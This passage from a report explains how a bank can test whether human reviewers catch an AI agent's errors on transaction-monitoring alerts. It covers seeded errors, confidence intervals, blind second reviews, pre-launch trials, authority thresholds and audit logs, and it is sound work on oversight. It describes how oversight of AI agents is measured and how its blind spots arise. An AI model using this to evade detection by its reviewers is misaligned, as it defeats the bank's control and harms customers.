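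They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on inserted threats also did better on covert tests, so the scores did reflect how well screeners detect real items. But they caught a smaller share of the real items (79% on average) than of the inserted ones. A bank's detection rate for seeded errors is probably also a little higher than its rate for real ones.

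The evidence that inserted threats keep people attentive is much weaker. Inserted threats are meant to make targets less rare and to motivate screeners with feedback. Screeners' scores rose over the four years, but they may have become familiar with the images, and the study had no comparison group that worked without inserted threats. Inserted threats may even do some harm, because a screener who is told that nothing was inserted may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

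In the example, seeding 2% of reviews would show each reviewer one extra error about every 1.7 working days. That is far less frequent than in the laboratory, where short bursts of frequent targets improved detection. Feedback on mistakes might help more, as it seemed to in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment. A bank should seed errors mainly to measure detection and treat any gain in attention as a bonus.

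No bank seems to have published results from planting errors in an agent's work to test its reviewers. The closest published test is Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands. A bank that plants errors to test its reviewers could use the same files to test a second AI that screens the agent's work, and could run thousands of them overnight because testing the AI doesn't take up reviewers' time.

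### Objections to seeding errors

Reviewers may see seeded errors as a trap, especially if managers use the results to punish people. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A bank would learn more by giving individual results only to the reviewer and the person who trains them, and team results to managers. The EDPS checklist calls for a review of the whole process after a failure, rather than a search for someone to blame.

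Reviewers may also game the tests. The easiest way to catch every seeded error is to reject everything, so the bank must count wrong rejections too. Hofer and Schwaninger found that some cabin baggage screeners never raised an alarm on bags without an inserted threat, while one raised an alarm on 19% of them. Some of those alarms may have been for real prohibited items, but people clearly differ in how readily they object. Reviewers might also warn one another about a test, which is a reason to give each person different files.

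Seeded errors may look artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta and colleagues, 2022) describes inserted threats that pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle above neatly packed items. Screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. A bank can check its own seeded errors by giving an experienced analyst 50 files, ten of which contain them, and asking the analyst to identify those ten. The analyst will find some by spotting the error, but should not be able to identify them by style or format.

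Reviewing six seeded errors a day at 12 minutes each takes 72 minutes across the team, or 2% of its time. Preparing them takes longer. If each file takes half an hour, 120 a month take 60 hours, about half of one person's productive time. Software can prepare variations on old files, but a person should check that each one contains the intended error and no others.

### How much a month of results can show

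A reviewer who completes 30 reviews a day does 600 in a month of 20 working days. If 2% of those contain a seeded error, the reviewer is tested 12 times. Catching nine of the errors gives a detection rate of 75%, but with so few tests, chance can strongly affect the rate.

A 95% confidence interval shows which true detection rates are reasonably compatible with the result. For a share *p* of *n* seeded errors, one standard method (the Wilson interval) is

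[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If a reviewer catches nine out of 12 errors, the interval for the detection rate runs from 47% to 91%, so the reviewer could be excellent or missing half the errors. The table shows how the interval narrows as the number of errors in the test grows and the detection rate stays at 75%.

| Who, and for how long | Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval |
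|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, one month | 12 | 9 | 47% to 91% |
| One reviewer, six months | 72 | 54 | 64% to 84% |
| One reviewer, one year | 144 | 108 | 67% to 81% |
| Ten reviewers, one month | 120 | 90 | 67% to 82% |

A bank can therefore judge the team every month, but it needs most of a year to judge an individual reviewer. If the airport figures applied to banks, a reviewer who saw 12 seeded errors a month would need about 18 months to reach the reliability of 0.8 recommended for decisions about individuals. The agent and the reviewer would probably both have changed by then.

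Comparing reviewers every month also risks blaming some of them for bad luck. If all ten reviewers have a true detection rate of 75%, there is a 43% chance that at least one of them catches half or fewer of their 12 seeded errors in a given month. A very poor month is a reason to read some files with the reviewer, but not enough for a penalty.

The team's result for each type of error is less certain too. With five equally common types, the team sees 24 of each in a month, and if it catches 18, the interval is 55% to 88%. Three months of results at the same rate would narrow the interval to 64% to 84%.

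### What a blind second review adds

Blind second reviews can catch mistakes that nobody thought to seed, because they use the agent's real outputs. Of the 40 reviews a day set aside for tests and second reviews, six go to seeded errors, which leaves 34 for blind second reviews. The 20 suggested earlier would produce some disputed cases to pass to senior investigators, but using all 34 would give a better measurement.

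Software should choose the 34 at random from the 260 alerts that reviewers read each day, including ones they rejected. The second reviewer sees the same evidence as the first, with no sign that the file is a repeat. At the disagreement rate assumed earlier, the senior investigators would receive three or four extra cases a day instead of two, and they have time for that many.

When most outputs are correct, a high rate of agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that they catch errors. Two reviewers who each rejected 2% of outputs at random would agree on about 96% of them, and two who approved everything would agree on all of them. A bank can learn more by looking at the errors that at least one reviewer found.

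Suppose that in a month of 680 second reviews, the first reviewers caught 32 errors and the second reviewers also caught 32, with 24 errors in both groups. The second reviewers therefore found 24 of the 32 errors that the first had found, or 75%. If the two sets of reviewers make unrelated mistakes, the bank can estimate the total as

32 × 32 ÷ 24 ≈ 43.

Between them they found 40, so about three errors got past both.

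But the reviewers' mistakes are probably related. If there were really 43 errors and a fifth of them looked right to everyone at the bank, two sets of reviewers who still caught 32 each would have about 30 in common. The same method would then put the total at 34 and the detection rate at 94%, when the true rate was 75%. Agreement between reviewers can make a review look much better than it is. If the estimate from second reviews is 94% and the estimate from seeded errors is 75%, the bank should look for types of error that all its reviewers miss.

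### Tracing losses and complaints back to the approval

A bank discovers some errors only when a customer complains or money disappears. It should then find the approval and establish whether anyone read the file, what the screen showed and which question should have exposed the mistake. Testers can also change the details of the case and use it as a seeded error.

Wrongly closed alerts seldom lead to complaints, so the bank has to look for them. Whenever it reports a customer to the authorities or receives a police request about one, it can check whether the agent closed any earlier alerts on that customer. Some of those closures will have been reasonable on the evidence available then, so the person judging them should not know about the later report or request.

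This evidence arrives late and unevenly. A fall in complaints this month may reflect reviews from last spring, or just fewer payments.

### A test before launch

Before an agent's decisions count, the bank can run it for four weeks without carrying out its actions. The agent works through every new alert and reviewers handle its proposals as they would after launch, but the bank still decides each case through its existing process. When the bank's decision differs from the agent's, a senior investigator can work out which was wrong.

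LatticeFlow AI's summary of the Singapore framework recommends first testing the agent itself, repeatedly and in realistic conditions, and checking whether it uses the right tools in the right order. The trial then tests the agent and its reviewers together.

The bank should set the required detection rate before the trial starts, because managers who have already announced a launch date will find reasons to accept a disappointing result. It should base the rate on how much harm it can tolerate. In the example, the 200 riskiest alerts contain 16 errors a day. If the bank can accept missing at most five of those errors, reviewers have to catch about 70%.

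A result of exactly 70% would not be enough, since it could easily come from a team whose true rate is 65%. A stricter rule would require the whole 95% interval to lie above 70%. With 120 seeded errors, the team would then have to catch at least 94. The result of 90 in the table above would fail because its interval starts at 67%. After a failure, the bank could train the reviewers or improve their screen, then run the trial again with new errors. If it only repeated the same trial until the team passed, the pass could be due to chance.

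The bank also needs limits on how often the agent is wrong and how often reviewers reject correct work. According to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm isn't ready for use. The ICO expects a written plan that sets out the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and it expects senior management to receive the results.

Reviewers will probably check more carefully during a trial than a year later, because they know they are being watched and the agent is new to them. The bank should therefore keep seeding errors after launch.

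### When to widen or narrow the agent's authority

A rule agreed in advance makes it harder for managers to expand the agent's authority after one good month or to ignore two bad months. The thresholds below assume a required detection rate of 70%.

| Result | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| At least 94 of 120 seeded errors caught in the trial | Starts using the agent, with approval wherever the bank planned it |
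| At least 270 of 360 caught over three months, and a low error rate on one type of alert | May let the agent close that type without approval, and keeps sampling it |
| Fewer than 84 of 120 caught two months in a row | Gives the agent less work until detection recovers |
| One serious failure, such as mixing up two customers' files | Stops the agent's work on that type of alert at once |
| A new underlying model, or a major change to the agent's instructions | Repeats the trial before the new version's actions take effect |

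Widening requires three months of results because a single month's results vary too much by chance. A team with a true detection rate of 75% would catch 94 or more errors in about one month in four. Narrowing requires less evidence because waiting for certainty lets errors through. Under the two-month rule, a team whose true rate had fallen to 65% would trigger narrowing nearly three times in four, while a team at 75% would trigger it less than 1% of the time.

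To justify removing the approval step for a type of alert, a bank needs good reviewers and must also know how often the agent is wrong on those alerts. If reviewers read 1,000 alerts of one type, find three errors and are known to catch 75% of errors, the best estimate is that the agent made four. Because three is a small count, the true number could plausibly be as high as 12. Whether 12 in 1,000 is acceptable depends on the type of alert.

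When a bank restricts an agent because reviewers are missing too many errors, it should give the agent less to do rather than send those reviewers more of its outputs. Someone else then has to take over the work. The ICO suggests having a fallback process, which could be fully manual, and agreeing how long it will run while developers fix the system.

When the agent changes, reviewers' knowledge of its weaknesses may go out of date. The EDPS checklist therefore calls for reassessing the oversight arrangements after every update.

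### What Singapore's MindForge handbook asks for

Singapore's most detailed guide for financial firms is the *AI Risk Management Operationalisation Handbook*, which MAS published in March 2026. It came out of Project MindForge, which MAS runs with the industry. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes the handbook's 17 recommendations, each with suggested practices, on oversight, risk management, the life cycle of an AI system, and skills and infrastructure. The handbook is not binding, and firms should apply it in proportion to their use of AI.

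The handbook is meant to help firms carry out MAS's guidelines on AI risk. According to Hogan Lovells, MAS's 2025 draft of those guidelines expected firms to test each use of AI in proportion to its risk and to review their controls on human oversight regularly. It also expected them to document development well enough for an independent party to understand the system and potentially reproduce its results. Hogan Lovells mentions neither seeded errors nor a minimum detection rate, so a bank that follows the handbook would probably still have to choose its own tests and thresholds.

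The accompanying case studies include one on DBS. Singapore Law Watch's *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* reports that the bank introduced its AI coding assistant, CodeBuddy, in phases with human oversight. DBS also tracks all its AI models in a central register, which would help it know when a model change calls for a new trial.

### What to record for auditors

An auditor needs to be able to reconstruct a decision, which a log entry that reads "approved, 14:32" doesn't allow. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium website, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI's recommendation. Six months later, many organisations could show that the override happened, but far fewer could show what the clinician saw or which version of the model made the recommendation.

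For each reviewed output, a bank should keep:

- the exact output, the version of the agent and the sources it used
- what the reviewer's screen showed, including any warning or confidence score
- which records the reviewer opened, how long the review took and how they answered each question
- the decision, the reason for any override and the result of any second review or escalation
- any later loss, complaint or report connected with it

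The bank should keep the seeded files, the test results and proof that none of the seeded files took effect. It should also record when it set the required detection rate, so that an auditor can confirm this happened before the bank saw the results. For each change to the agent's authority, it should record who approved the change and what evidence they relied on.

Common standards for these records are still being developed. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisor, refers to a European standard on logging and human oversight that was still in preparation in December 2025. The AI Act usually requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, but banks should be wary of keeping them for only that long. If a wrongly closed alert comes to light after a year, the bank will need the record of who approved the closure and what they could see.
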